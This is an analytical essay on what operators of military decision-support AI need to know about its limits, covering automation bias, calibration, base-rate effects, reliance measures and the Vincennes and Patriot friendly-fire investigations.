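# Interpretability requirements for military AI: making clear to operators what a system can and cannot do

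## What operators of military AI need to know about it

A decision-support system is software that gives a person information or recommendations and leaves the decision to that person. Such systems go back to the 1970s. Engineers wrote the early ones by hand, as intricate decision trees, and *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes how machine learning then changed the method. Developers now give a program many examples, such as photographs in which someone has labelled every tank, and the program adjusts its own settings until its answers fit the labels. Nobody writes down the rules it then uses to tell a tank from a lorry. A patient reader could find the cases that a decision tree's makers forgot, but with a trained model somebody has to find such cases by testing and then tell the operators.

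The operator is the person who uses the system's output in a task. SIPRI (2025), the peace research institute in Stockholm, points out that a false identification by an autonomous weapon can lead straight to a lethal strike, whereas with decision support it causes harm only if someone acts on it. The operator is therefore a safeguard, but only if they have some idea of when an identification is likely to be false. Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that putting a human in front of a machine does not by itself reduce the risk, and that armed forces that think it does have a false sense of security.

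### Types of system and how they go wrong

Wood and colleagues want people to stop saying "AI" in these debates because the word covers systems with quite different weaknesses. Three types of system matter most here.

In a typical use of image recognition, a drone films a road, a model draws a box round every vehicle it classifies as military, and an analyst looks at the boxes. The model may put a box round a tractor or miss a camouflaged tank. How often it makes either error depends largely on how closely the new footage matches its training images in terrain, season, sensor and camera angle.

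Data-fusion software combines many sources into one picture. MetaConstellation, a product of the American company Palantir, takes in satellite images, radar, acoustic sensors, ship-tracking signals and social media posts. Separate models extract objects and names from each source, and the software alerts users when the data meet conditions they have set. This is Palantir's own account, which Wood and colleagues complain journalists tend to repeat unexamined. Some systems also rank possible targets, as Israel's Lavender does with people. An error in any feed can move an item up the list, and the item's position does not show which feed was wrong. A high rank also does not mean the evidence is strong, because one candidate will rank first even when the evidence for all of them is weak. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial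 Intelligence* (2025) adds that when several such systems feed one another, a single error can spread through a whole planning process.

An intelligence officer might ask a language model to summarize forty reports on one page, or to propose three ways of moving a brigade across a river. According to *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024), a paper written for commanders, these models state falsehoods in the same assured tone as facts and can invent reasons for a recommendation. Their scope is also vague. Some vendors' demonstrations present one chatbot that identifies enemy units, searches the literature, drafts plans and sends commands to a drone. An operator who has seen it do one of these tasks well has little reason to suspect that nobody tested the others.

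### Who needs to know, and what they ask

How much a person needs to understand about an AI system depends on their job. DAIS's *Achieving Rapid Trust of Adaptable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a summary of British and American defence research, makes this point by describing six roles that people can have in relation to such a system. In an armed force, the questions people need answered divide roughly as follows.

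| Person | Question |
|---|---|
| Operator | Do I act on this output now, or check it first? |
| Commander | For which missions and in which conditions may my unit use the system, and when do I withdraw it? |
| Legal adviser | Can someone who relies on this output still judge whether an attack is lawful? |
| Tester | In which conditions does it fail, how often, and what do users do when it fails? |
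| Buyer | Does it do what the seller claims, on our task and with our data? |
| Developer | What causes the errors, and which changes call for new tests? |

Probasco and colleagues propose that commanders treat permission to use a system much like rules of engagement, tightening, loosening or cancelling it as the situation changes. Legal advisers need to consider the ICRC's position that people, never the software, must decide whether a target is lawful, and that they must weigh the software's output against all other information reasonably available. Buyers have to look beyond the size of the training set, which doesn't measure error rates however large it is. Hanwha, a South Korean manufacturer, advertises an anti-tank missile whose algorithm learned from more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this would make between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of film, though the conversion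 is a little unfair because Hanwha may have picked the frames for variety.

The operator has the least time of anyone in the table and the least ability to find answers independently, since nobody runs a test series during a watch. If the tester's findings reach the buyer but not the operator, the operator has only the screen and personal experience to rely on.

### Purpose, performance and process

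Most of what operators want to know falls under three headings that automation researchers set out long ago. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of why people rely on machines too much or too little, call them purpose, performance and process. Purpose is why the designers built the system, and therefore whether someone is now using it as they intended. Performance is what the system does, including how reliable it has been and at which tasks. Process is how it works, which for an operator looking at a screen usually means why it gave a particular output.

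An example from Probasco and colleagues, a model that finds flooded buildings in overhead images, shows why the difference matters. Suppose its developers trained it on Houston and a relief unit wants to use it in Germany, where the landscape looks very different. The unit can read on a single page what the model is for, how often it erred on images of Houston, and that nobody has tried it on German ones. No single output contains any of this. Now suppose the model marks a roof as flooded and the operator wants to know why. A display could highlight the parts of the image that most influenced the result. If these show dark slate and no water, the operator has good reason to discard this output, but still doesn't know how often the model confuses slate with water, because measuring an error rate requires many cases in which somebody knows the right answer.

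Documentation means written statements of a system's purpose, training data, test results, conditions of use and known failures. It answers questions about purpose and performance. An explanation appears with an output and is meant to show why the system produced it, so it answers the question about process. Lee and See point out that people draw inferences from one kind of knowledge to another, and a run of strange explanations could expose a fault that no tester had looked for. Still, neither replaces the other. The ICRC asks developers to record the limits of their testing and make that record available to users, including whether the system has only ever run in simulation, which no explanation of an output would reveal.

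Interpretability is how far a person can understand why a model produces its outputs, whether from its inner workings or from its behaviour. It differs from explanation, because a system can give an explanation that teaches its user nothing or misleads them. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by an expert committee of the US National Academies, cites studies in which explanations increased people's trust without giving them any meaningful new information.

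Time pressure also limits how much operators can use explanations. The committee distinguishes a display that shows what a system is doing in real time from an explanation that gives the reasons for an output afterwards. It expects operators under time pressure to decide mostly by the display, and explanations to help them understand the system better next time. This is a judgement rather than an experimental result, and the committee also reports a rival view that people in combat will be too busy to examine the system at all and will have to learn about it in training, briefings and debriefings. On either view, operators need much of their information about the system before the mission.

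The screen can usefully show how confident the system is. DAIS wants military AI to be "uncertainty-aware", so that users can see both what a model has learned and which cases are beyond its competence. Confidence figures help only if they are calibrated, meaning that answers given at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Wording also matters. Probasco and colleagues compare the message "there is a 90% chance of an uprising" with a message that unrest followed in 90% of the cases in which observers had seen the same indicators. Both give the same number, but only the second shows a commander what it is based on, and it prompts the question of how many cases there were.

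### Trusting too much and too little

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. An operator can trust a system without relying on it, for example when there is no time to switch it on. Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the system can do in the given conditions. Trust can also be about right on average but wrong in a particular case, so Lee and See add that it should be specific, changing with what the system can do in each function and at each moment. An analyst who accepts the vehicle detector's boxes at noon and checks each of them at dusk has specific trust, provided that dusk is when the detector fails.

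Automation bias is over-reliance on automation, which researchers observe in people's behavior. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for instance by accepting the system's label of a school bus as a missile launcher. An error of omission occurs when a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, such as by overlooking a launcher that the system did not label.

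*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which participants prescribed drugs with the help of software that warned of mistakes. Correct warnings cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to warn of a real mistake, participants missed 28.7% more errors than they did without the software. This last result matters particularly for interpretability, because when a system flags nothing, there is usually no output to explain. In that case, knowing how often the system misses things protects the operator, and that knowledge has to come from testing and documentation.

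The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a system's advice even when it is more reliable than the alternative. Kahn describes a case in which the US Navy trains pilots to overcome it. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 fighter from an aircraft carrier, the pilot keeps both hands off the stick, because the flight computer sets the angle of climb better than even an excellent pilot would and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so it sometimes means not intervening. Kahn and colleagues also warn against assuming that less automation bias means more algorithm aversion. A person cannot over-rely on a system and be averse to it at the same time, but may do neither.

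### Why war makes limits hard to learn

The Navy can simply tell its pilots whether a pilot or the computer handles a catapult launch better, because the task is narrow, repetitive and well understood, as few battlefield judgements are.

One reason is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a model and those in which people use it. It happens even in peacetime. Models that predicted shopping and traffic began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. In war, the opponent tries to cause it. The ICRC notes that each side keeps changing its tactics to surprise the other, and that training data can therefore lose their value soon after the fighting starts. Opponents also use deliberate deception, such as decoys, and a good decoy more or less creates a distribution shift.

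The operator may see no sign that a system has become unreliable. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a paper on medical AI, describes how a normally reliable model can give confident but wrong answers when it meets an unfamiliar case, and how a busy clinician does not question them. A military analyst on a night shift is in much the same position.

Evidence about failures is also scarce. Weather forecasters have vast numbers of measurements, known physical laws, and the next day's weather to check their forecasts against, while a military analyst faces an opponent who hides its most valuable equipment, of which there may be few examples. Probasco and colleagues cite research which found that few tactical or operational models, apart from those built on physics, have ever been adequately validated. Using a system also provides little feedback. After a strike on a building,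 the unit may wait weeks for an assessment or never learn who was inside, and a target that the system missed may leave no trace. For this reason, the ICRC recommends reviewing each operation afterward to examine how reliable the outputs were and how people responded to them.

Without such feedback, operators can learn the wrong lesson from experience. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility. Twelve of the next forty were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong, while inexperienced ones fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The AI was a simulation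 and reading mammograms is not targeting, so the percentages will not carry over to military use. But it is probably also true of military operators that long practice at a task does not give them knowledge of the tool. The experts knew mammograms very well, but all they knew about the product was that it had been right ten times. Kahn and colleagues quote an earlier review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with automation that is constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. If that holds in the field, a unit will be least prepared for a change in the enemy's methods after a long run of good outputs.

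The system itself may also change. The National Academies observe that suppliers can update software remotely with little notice to the operator. In a coalition, an operator may have to work with a partner's system without any training on it. Learning all of this takes time, which armed forces hope to save by buying decision-support software. The ICRC suggests that they slow down on purpose at certain points in planning to allow for deliberation, but each pause gives up some of the speed they bought the software for.

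## How knowing a system's limits changes the quality of decisions

Suppose an operator has to decide whether vehicles in drone footage are military. Working alone, the operator is right 72% of the time, whatever the terrain. A decision-support system is right 90% of the time in open desert and 55% of the time in a city, and half the footage comes from each. With these made-up numbers, we can calculate how much different kinds of knowledge about the system would improve the operator's decisions.

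| What the operator does | Right in the desert | Right in the city | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows the system | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Always follows it | 90% | 55% | 72.5% |
| Follows it only in the desert | 90% | 72% | 81% |
| Follows it only in the city | 72% | 55% | 63.5% |

An operator who knows only the system's average accuracy can gain half a point by always following it, while one who knows that it does badly in cities can gain nine points. The average also depends on the mix of footage. A manufacturer who tested the system on nine desert clips for every city clip would get an average accuracy of 86.5%, and could truthfully quote that figure to a unit about to fight in a city.

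Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, generalize this kind of comparison. Their baseline is the score from always following the system or never following it, whichever is higher, which is 72.5% here. Their benchmark is the best score anyone could reach by deciding case by case, which is 81% if terrain is the only clue. They divide a person's shortfall from the benchmark into reliance loss, which comes from following the system too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. An operator who tosses a coin each time follows the system as often as one who follows it only in the desert, which is half the time, but scores 72.25%. Most of that shortfall is discrimination loss. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a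 more extreme example. If a system is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, they may be right anywhere from a third of the time to always.

Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. The participants followed the AI a little too often, but this barely lowered their performance. Following it on the wrong questions lowered their performance much more. The benchmark is generous because it treats each answer as predictable, but the researchers report that a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusion.

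### What the operator has to know, and when it helps

The 81% depends on the operator being better than the system in the city. Suppose the operator's 72% is an average of 90% in the desert and 54% in the city, because rubble and shadows confuse people as well. Knowing where the system fails then gains nothing, and 72.5% is the best anyone can do by choosing between the two answers. If the operator instead scores 54% in the desert and 90% in the city, the same knowledge brings the score to 90%. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) reports a similar pattern in experiments. Telling people how an AI performed on particular groups of cases could improve joint results, but the benefit depended partly on whether they could correct an answer once they knew it was wrong. In the field, an operator who can't correct the answer may still ask for another sensor or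 wait.

Desert versus city is also an unusually easy distinction. A real vehicle detector might fail in the desert too, but only at dusk and from a low camera angle. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) found that people's picture of an AI depends on how random its errors are and how simple its error boundary is, meaning the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong.

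Operators who learn a system's limits, even complicated ones, can work around them instead of only accepting or rejecting its output. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study in which researchers planted faults in an AI that fought simulated battles. One fault made its troops stop attacking whenever an enemy stood in the bottom-left quadrant and the player had an odd number of marines. A participant who understood this could use their own units to lure the enemy out of the quadrant, so that the AI kept working. The paper suggests that a team may sometimes perform better with a simpler, less capable AI, because people can learn how it behaves.

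People who aren't told a system's limits will probably misjudge them. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's performance on different tasks to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that it isn't. An operator who has watched the detector do well in the desert is likely to expect the same in the city.

A software update can also change where a system is reliable, a problem that *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) raises. Suppose an update raises the model's accuracy to 85% in the city but lowers it to 65% in the desert. Its average rises from 72.5% to 75%, but the accuracy of an operator who still follows it only in the desert drops from 81% to 68.5%. That operator would now do better without the system.

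### Why most alarms can be false

A detector can have low error rates and still be wrong about most of the objects it flags. Suppose a set of images shows 1,000 objects, 20 of which are missile launchers. A detector with 95% sensitivity flags 95% of the launchers, or 19. If it also has 95% specificity, it leaves 95% of the other 980 objects unflagged and wrongly flags the remaining 5%, or 49. Of its 68 flags, 19 are correct, or 28%.

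A flagged object is unlikely to be a launcher because the base rate, the share of real targets among all the objects, is only 2%. Before the detector runs, the odds that an object is a launcher are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The detector flags 95% of launchers and 5% of other objects, so a flag multiplies the odds by 19. The odds are then 19 to 49, a probability of about 28%.

If 200 of the 1,000 objects were launchers, the same detector would raise 230 flags, and 83% of them would be right. With only two launchers, about 4% of the flags would be right. So if a campaign destroys most of the enemy's launchers and nothing else changes, the flags become less trustworthy even though the detector works as well as before. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide here. With 20 launchers among the 1,000 objects, this detector classifies 950 objects correctly, while one that never flagged anything would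 classify 980 correctly.

People, including experts, often overlook base rates. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, give the standard medical example. If 1% of women in a population have breast cancer, and a mammogram has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, only about 7% of positive results are correct. Asked how likely a woman with a positive result is to have cancer, physicians have given the sensitivity instead. Counts such as "19 of 68 flags" make the problem easier than percentages do, although von Felten and colleagues note that people still have to do some mental arithmetic. A military unit may also not know, even roughly, how many launchers are out there, which makes the problem harder.

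One of the 932 unflagged objects is a launcher. An operator who ignores all the unflagged objects will be right about 99.9% of them, but will miss one launcher in 20.

### What a confidence figure has to mean

Software could do the base-rate sum for the operator and show "28%" next to each flag. In formal terms, such figures are calibrated if, for every value c that the system gives,

P(the answer is right | the stated confidence is c) = c.

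Testers can check whether a system's stated confidence is accurate by collecting outputs whose right answers they know, grouping them by stated confidence, and comparing each group's confidence with the share that was right. A reliability diagram plots this comparison, and a calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, draw such diagrams for models that detect computer intrusions, and correct the models' raw scores with a function that maps them to more realistic probabilities.

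A figure can be calibrated without being useful. In the desert-and-city example, a system that showed 72.5% for every image would be perfectly calibrated over the whole set but no help to the operator. A system that showed 90% in the desert and 55% in the city would also be calibrated, and an operator who compared each figure with their own 72% and relied on whichever was higher would reach 81%. A figure calibrated under one set of conditions can also be wrong under another. The 28% figure would be badly wrong if the images contained 200 launchers, even if nothing else about the war had changed.

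What the operator should do at 28% depends on what a mistake costs. If p is the probability that the alarm is real, ignoring it has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss, and acting on it has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. Chowdhury and Tanvir derive the point at which acting becomes the cheaper choice:

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

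If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is one in eleven, or about 9%. In Chowdhury and Tanvir's setting, however, acting only means that an analyst investigates further. For a strike, a false alarm could be far worse than a miss, and if it is ten times as bad, the threshold rises to 91%. The same 28% could then justify a second pass by the drone but not a missile strike. The law on attacks does not reduce to this calculation, and there is no agreed way to put a number on a civilian's death. Chowdhury and Tanvir report much lower losses with their threshold, but they simulated the analysts and wrote the rules for how those analysts responded to confidence, so it is still unknown how real people would use such a display.

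### Measuring appropriate reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, splits appropriate reliance into telling right advice from wrong and acting on the difference. To see whether people do both, an experimenter asks for an answer before showing the advice and for another one afterwards. Two measures, which von Felten and colleagues take from earlier work by Schemmer and others, then compare the answers:

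- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = initially wrong answers that the person corrects after right advice / all initially wrong answers followed by right advice.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = initially right answers that the person keeps against wrong advice / all initially right answers followed by wrong advice.

Ideally, both measures would be 1. Someone who accepts all advice scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who ignores all advice scores the reverse, so a single number is not enough. The measures exclude cases where the person's first answer already matched the advice, because it is impossible to tell whether the person relied on the system or simply agreed with it.

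Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, used both measures with 57 people who checked alerts about cyberattacks on drones. The system was wrong on six of its 20 alerts. RAIR was 0.35 without explanations, 0.50 with a dashboard of explanations and 0.48 with a chatbot that gave them in conversation. RSR fell from 0.57 without explanations to 0.29 with the dashboard and 0.11 with the chatbot. Accuracy rose from 62% to 74% with the dashboard and 71% with the chatbot, but a participant who accepted every verdict would have scored 70%.

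An explanation can raise or lower operators' accuracy, depending on how often the advice is right, without making them any better at telling good advice from bad. If it makes them accept 10 percentage points more of both the right and the wrong advice, the gap between the two acceptance rates, which shows whether they can tell the difference, stays the same. In a yes-or-no task, accuracy then changes by 10 × (2q − 1) points, where q is the share of advice that is right. In the desert, where q is 90%, accuracy rises by 8 points, and in the city it rises by 1 point. For an operator reviewing the 68 launcher flags, of which 28% are right, it falls by 4.4 points.

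In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with AI advice that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only an overall verdict. Others also saw what the AI concluded from the photographs and from the technical data, with an explanation for each. This fuller display raised acceptance of right advice from 67.8% to 77.4%, but it lowered rejection of wrong advice from 43.8% to 35.4%. The gap in acceptance between right and wrong advice therefore rose only from 11.6 to 12.8 points. Explanations on their own raised acceptance of right advice with no measurable loss in the rejection of wrong advice.

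Guo and colleagues point out that an explanation derived from the data and the model's advice adds nothing for an ideally rational person who already has both. Real operators can overlook something in an image, and an explanation might direct them to it. This is roughly the idea behind *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), which examines why explanations so rarely help people make better decisions. An explanation that points to a launch tube gives the operator something to look for, while one that lists the weights of forty image features mostly just reassures them.

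All these measures assume that a decision has a right answer. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that researchers apply them to decisions that may not have one. Their example is a hiker who follows a correct recommendation for the shorter path, finds no shelter there from a storm, slips and is hurt. They argue that Guo and colleagues' framework works only once somebody has settled the options and goals. This objection seems right, but it matters less for some military uses than for others. Whether a vehicle is a launcher has a right answer, even if nobody finds it out in time. RAIR and RSR can't score a decision such as whether a brigade should cross a river at the northern bridge, because it may not have a right answer.

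### Why better systems can make people less careful

The time it takes to find an error helps explain the link between steady accuracy and automation bias, which Kahn and colleagues call paradoxical. If each check takes two minutes, an operator finds an average of one error per 20 minutes of checking when the system errs once in ten outputs, but one per 200 minutes when it errs once in a hundred. In the second case, 99 of every 100 checks will have seemed a waste of time.

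People seem to adjust how much they trust an AI based on what they have just seen. In the experiment from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), which Guo and colleagues reanalysed, participants learned after each answer whether it was right. One participant, judging beer reviews, followed the AI's recommendation every time after getting several wrong on their own. Another, judging book reviews, stopped relying on the AI after two bad recommendations. Both are reasonable ways to learn, but they produce a single level of trust for all cases.

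Operators can have more automation bias and still let fewer mistakes through overall. Suppose they catch 60% of the errors of a system that is right 90% of the time, but only 20% of the errors of one that is right 99% of the time. In 1,000 outputs, they miss 40 errors with the weaker system and 8 with the better one, so the armed force should still buy the better one. But if the better system's accuracy drops to 55% in a city and operators still catch only 20% of its errors, they miss 360. Operators who knew that accuracy would drop there could at least start checking more carefully when they arrived.

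### When a second look adds nothing

A human reviewer is a useful check on a machine if the two make different mistakes. Suppose an analyst who also has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity reviews the 68 flags. If the analyst's errors are independent of the detector's, a confirmation multiplies the odds that a flag is right by 19 again, from 19 to 49 up to 361 to 49, and 88% of the confirmed flags are right. But if the analyst looks at the same image, and the 49 false flags are decoys good enough to deceive anyone who sees it, the analyst confirms all 68 flags and 28% of them are right, as before.

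A unit could find out whether reviewers are accepting the detector's flags without checking them by tracking how many they confirm. An analyst who assessed the flags independently would confirm only about 20 of the 68. If a reviewer confirms nearly all of them, either the detector is much better than its test results indicate or the reviewer isn't checking them.

An AI that is no more accurate than a person can still improve that person's decisions if the two make different errors. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, the AI got 65% of the law-school questions right and people in a pilot got 67%, yet people who saw its advice and confidence did 20.1% better than people working alone. For book reviews the gain was 2.2%. The paper attributes much of this difference to how few book reviews were hard for people but easy for the AI. A reviewer who sees the same image as the machine can therefore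 still help if they know something the image doesn't show, for instance that the building on the corner is a school. They help much less if they know only what is in the image, or if they see the machine's answer first and adopt it.

Software can also make one system's output look like two independent opinions. In the used-car experiment, the same model judged the photographs and the technical data in separate requests. Mishra and colleagues chose the cases so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two verdicts agreed. Participants still treated agreement as confirmation. When the verdicts agreed, displaying them cut rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When they disagreed, displaying them made no difference. The participants were ordinary car buyers who got no feedback, and the experiment can't show why agreement persuaded them. But a data-fusion display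 could lead operators to the same mistake, because two entries that support each other may come from one model, or from two reports that repeat the same intercepted message. An operator who sees three matching indicators next to a target needs to know how many separate sources they come from.

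## What investigators found after the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The crews used software that tracked or classified aircraft, and official investigators later reconstructed what it had shown and how people had interpreted it.

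### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that joins radar, computers, displays and weapons. The fullest account of what Aegis showed is the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and his team compared the ship's data tapes, almost second by second, with what the crew remembered. General George Crist of US Central Command and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added opinions, and the three disagree on some important points.

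Iranian gunboats had fired on the Vincennes's helicopter, and the ship began shelling them at 06:43 GMT. Four minutes later Flight 655, an Airbus on a regular run to Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas 27 minutes late. Iranian fighters also used that airport. The Vincennes detected the airliner 47 nautical miles away, and an operator labelled it "unknown assumed enemy", as standing orders required for every track that began in Iran.

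The identification supervisor looked at a list of airline flights. He then read a transponder code on his console that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He announced a possible F-14 to the other stations, and a colleague tagged the aircraft "F-14" on the large screens. The ship radioed repeated warnings and got no answer. One officer jumped up and said that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand in acknowledgment. Rogers had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but he let it come closer. In the last half-minute before his decision, he heard that it was descending. He turned the firing key at 06:54:05. The first missile hit 38 seconds later, while the aircraft was still climbing.

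The tapes and the crew's reports differ on most of the points that might have separated an airliner from a fighter.

| | What the tapes show | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Mode III, code 6760, throughout | Mode II, code 1100, which Iranian F-14s used |
| Altitude | Rising steadily, to about 12,400 feet at 12 miles | Falling; several people later recalled about 7,800 feet |
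| Speed | About 380 knots near the end | Increasing; 445 knots in the ship's report afterwards |
| Course | Inside the airway, 3.4 miles from its centre line | Off the usual route and moving to attack |

Civil and military aircraft both answer in Mode III, but the Airbus had no equipment for Mode II, so the Mode II code probably came from another aircraft. The supervisor's transponder panel picked up replies from a limited area called the range gate. He placed the gate over the flight as it left Bandar Abbas, but the gate did not move with the aircraft, so for almost 90 seconds the panel could still pick up replies from the airfield. Atmospheric conditions that day also carried signals unusually far. Fogarty thought a military aircraft on the ground could have answered. Nobody could confirm the source, but the main Aegis computer, which ties each reply to a particular track, never recorded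 a Mode II reply from Flight 655.

### Did Aegis identify the airliner?

Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified Flight 655 as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. They use the case to argue that algorithm aversion can do as much harm as automation bias. The investigation contradicts their account. According to Crowe, nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and people still had to judge that themselves. The ship's radar operators couldn't tell a large aircraft from a small one. Fogarty's report lists an automatic rule for labelling tracks, but it applied only to those at or above 55,000 feet and 1,150 knots, and the only label it gave was "assumed enemy". The crew assigned both of Flight 655's labels, and neither was "airliner".

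Aegis did have accurate data that fitted an airliner, including the steady climb, the Mode III code and a position inside a commercial airway. None of this was conclusive, since Iranian military aircraft also answered in Mode III and sometimes flew along airline routes. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. This does not mean that the system correctly identified the aircraft and the crew overruled it.

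Algorithm aversion is also a poor description of what the crew did, because they had no advice to reject. They believed the transponder panel when it misled them, which looks more like over-reliance. A few minutes later they overlooked or misread a correct altitude.

The frigate USS Sides, 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft. The frigate's captain judged the aircraft no threat because of its course relative to his ship, what an F-14 could do against ships, the absence of radar emissions and what earlier flights had done, so he reached the right decision without knowing that it was an airliner. Two of his crew thought it was one and remembered telling the officer on watch, who did not remember hearing this. The comparison is a little unfair to the Vincennes, which was in a gunfight and had the aircraft flying towards it.

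### What the Vincennes crew needed to know

The identification supervisor seems not to have known, or to have forgotten under pressure, that the range gate on his panel stays where the operator puts it. Fogarty recommended that the Navy make sure operators knew the strengths and weaknesses of the panel's settings, and that it look for a way to make the gate follow the selected aircraft. The second fix seems better because it would protect an operator who forgot how the gate works. A display showing where each reply came from would have helped too.

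The large screens that Rogers and his senior officers watched couldn't show altitude. Operators saw it as a number on a small text display, along with range, course, speed and other figures, and had to compare it with an earlier number to tell whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Crowe wanted the Navy to consider showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens, and to find a way to separate crucial information from the rest.

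It is less certain that a better screen would have stopped the false reports of a descent, because investigators never fully explained them. Fogarty suggested that the crew member who made most of them may have read out ranges that others took for altitudes, or confused the two numbers on his display. Navy medical specialists thought he had become convinced of an F-14 attack and unconsciously made the evidence fit that belief.

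Rogers's main adviser on air threats had the correct altitude on the console in front of him, but he passed on the false reports without checking. The adviser told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he knew to be reliable. Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, which would have sounded like confirmation to Rogers, though Crowe noted that they may not have reached that view independently. Rogers got his picture of the air threat by listening to his officers, so an explanation on an operator's screen would not have reached him either.

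Some of the crew's training had also relied on a cue that could not distinguish an Iranian fighter from an Iranian airliner. In an exercise near the Philippines that May, they picked out attacking aircraft from other traffic mainly by Mode IV, a coded reply that friendly military aircraft give but Iranian fighters and airliners do not. Experience in the Gulf may also have misled them. In the month before the shootdown, American ships there challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. But crews choose which aircraft to challenge, so these figures are weak evidence of what was in the air. Bandar Abbas had ten airline flights scheduled for 3 July, while its F-14s had been flying one patrol a day. Fogarty recommended live missile exercises in which some of the target drones fly like airliners, which would at least give crews practice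 at holding fire.

The three senior officers disagreed about whether better information would have saved the aircraft. Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that either this report or the F-14 identification was decisive. He argued that even without the F-14 identification, the aircraft would have stayed "assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. It had taken off from a military airfield during a battle, was heading straight for the ship, and ignored the warnings.

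If Crowe is right, the first label may have mattered more than the mistaken identification. The label "assumed enemy" came from a rule about all tracks from Iran, not from evidence about this one. Even a crew that knows where such a label comes from can, a few minutes later, require proof to remove it. Crist committed to having the labeling rule corrected.

Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of the aircraft, and the gunboats took up much of his attention during that time. He could have used an arrow showing whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, but he probably didn't have time to read a paragraph of reasons.

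### What went wrong with Patriot

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, examined how Patriot had performed in Iraq. The batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles and had no general air-defence task, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. In the two fatal incidents, the batteries fired at coalition aircraft after classifying one as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response.

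Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, and operators had been trained to trust the software. The Board accepted that defending against a heavy missile attack would require such a design, but conditions in Iraq were different. In 30 days, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same region. False alarms were almost certain in these conditions, and operators trained to trust the software had little reason to expect them.

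The reason is the low base rate, as with the flagged missile launchers. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is only about one in 20,000, but they were also two of the 11 engagements that the Board describes, or 18%. An operator deciding whether an alarm is real needs the second figure, which nobody could have known before the war. Someone could still have warned crews that, with so many friendly aircraft about, even a very rare error would produce some false alarms.

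The Board considered Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, judging eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so. That record is compatible with the two shootdowns, because a system's success rate against missiles does not measure how often it mistakes an aircraft for a missile.

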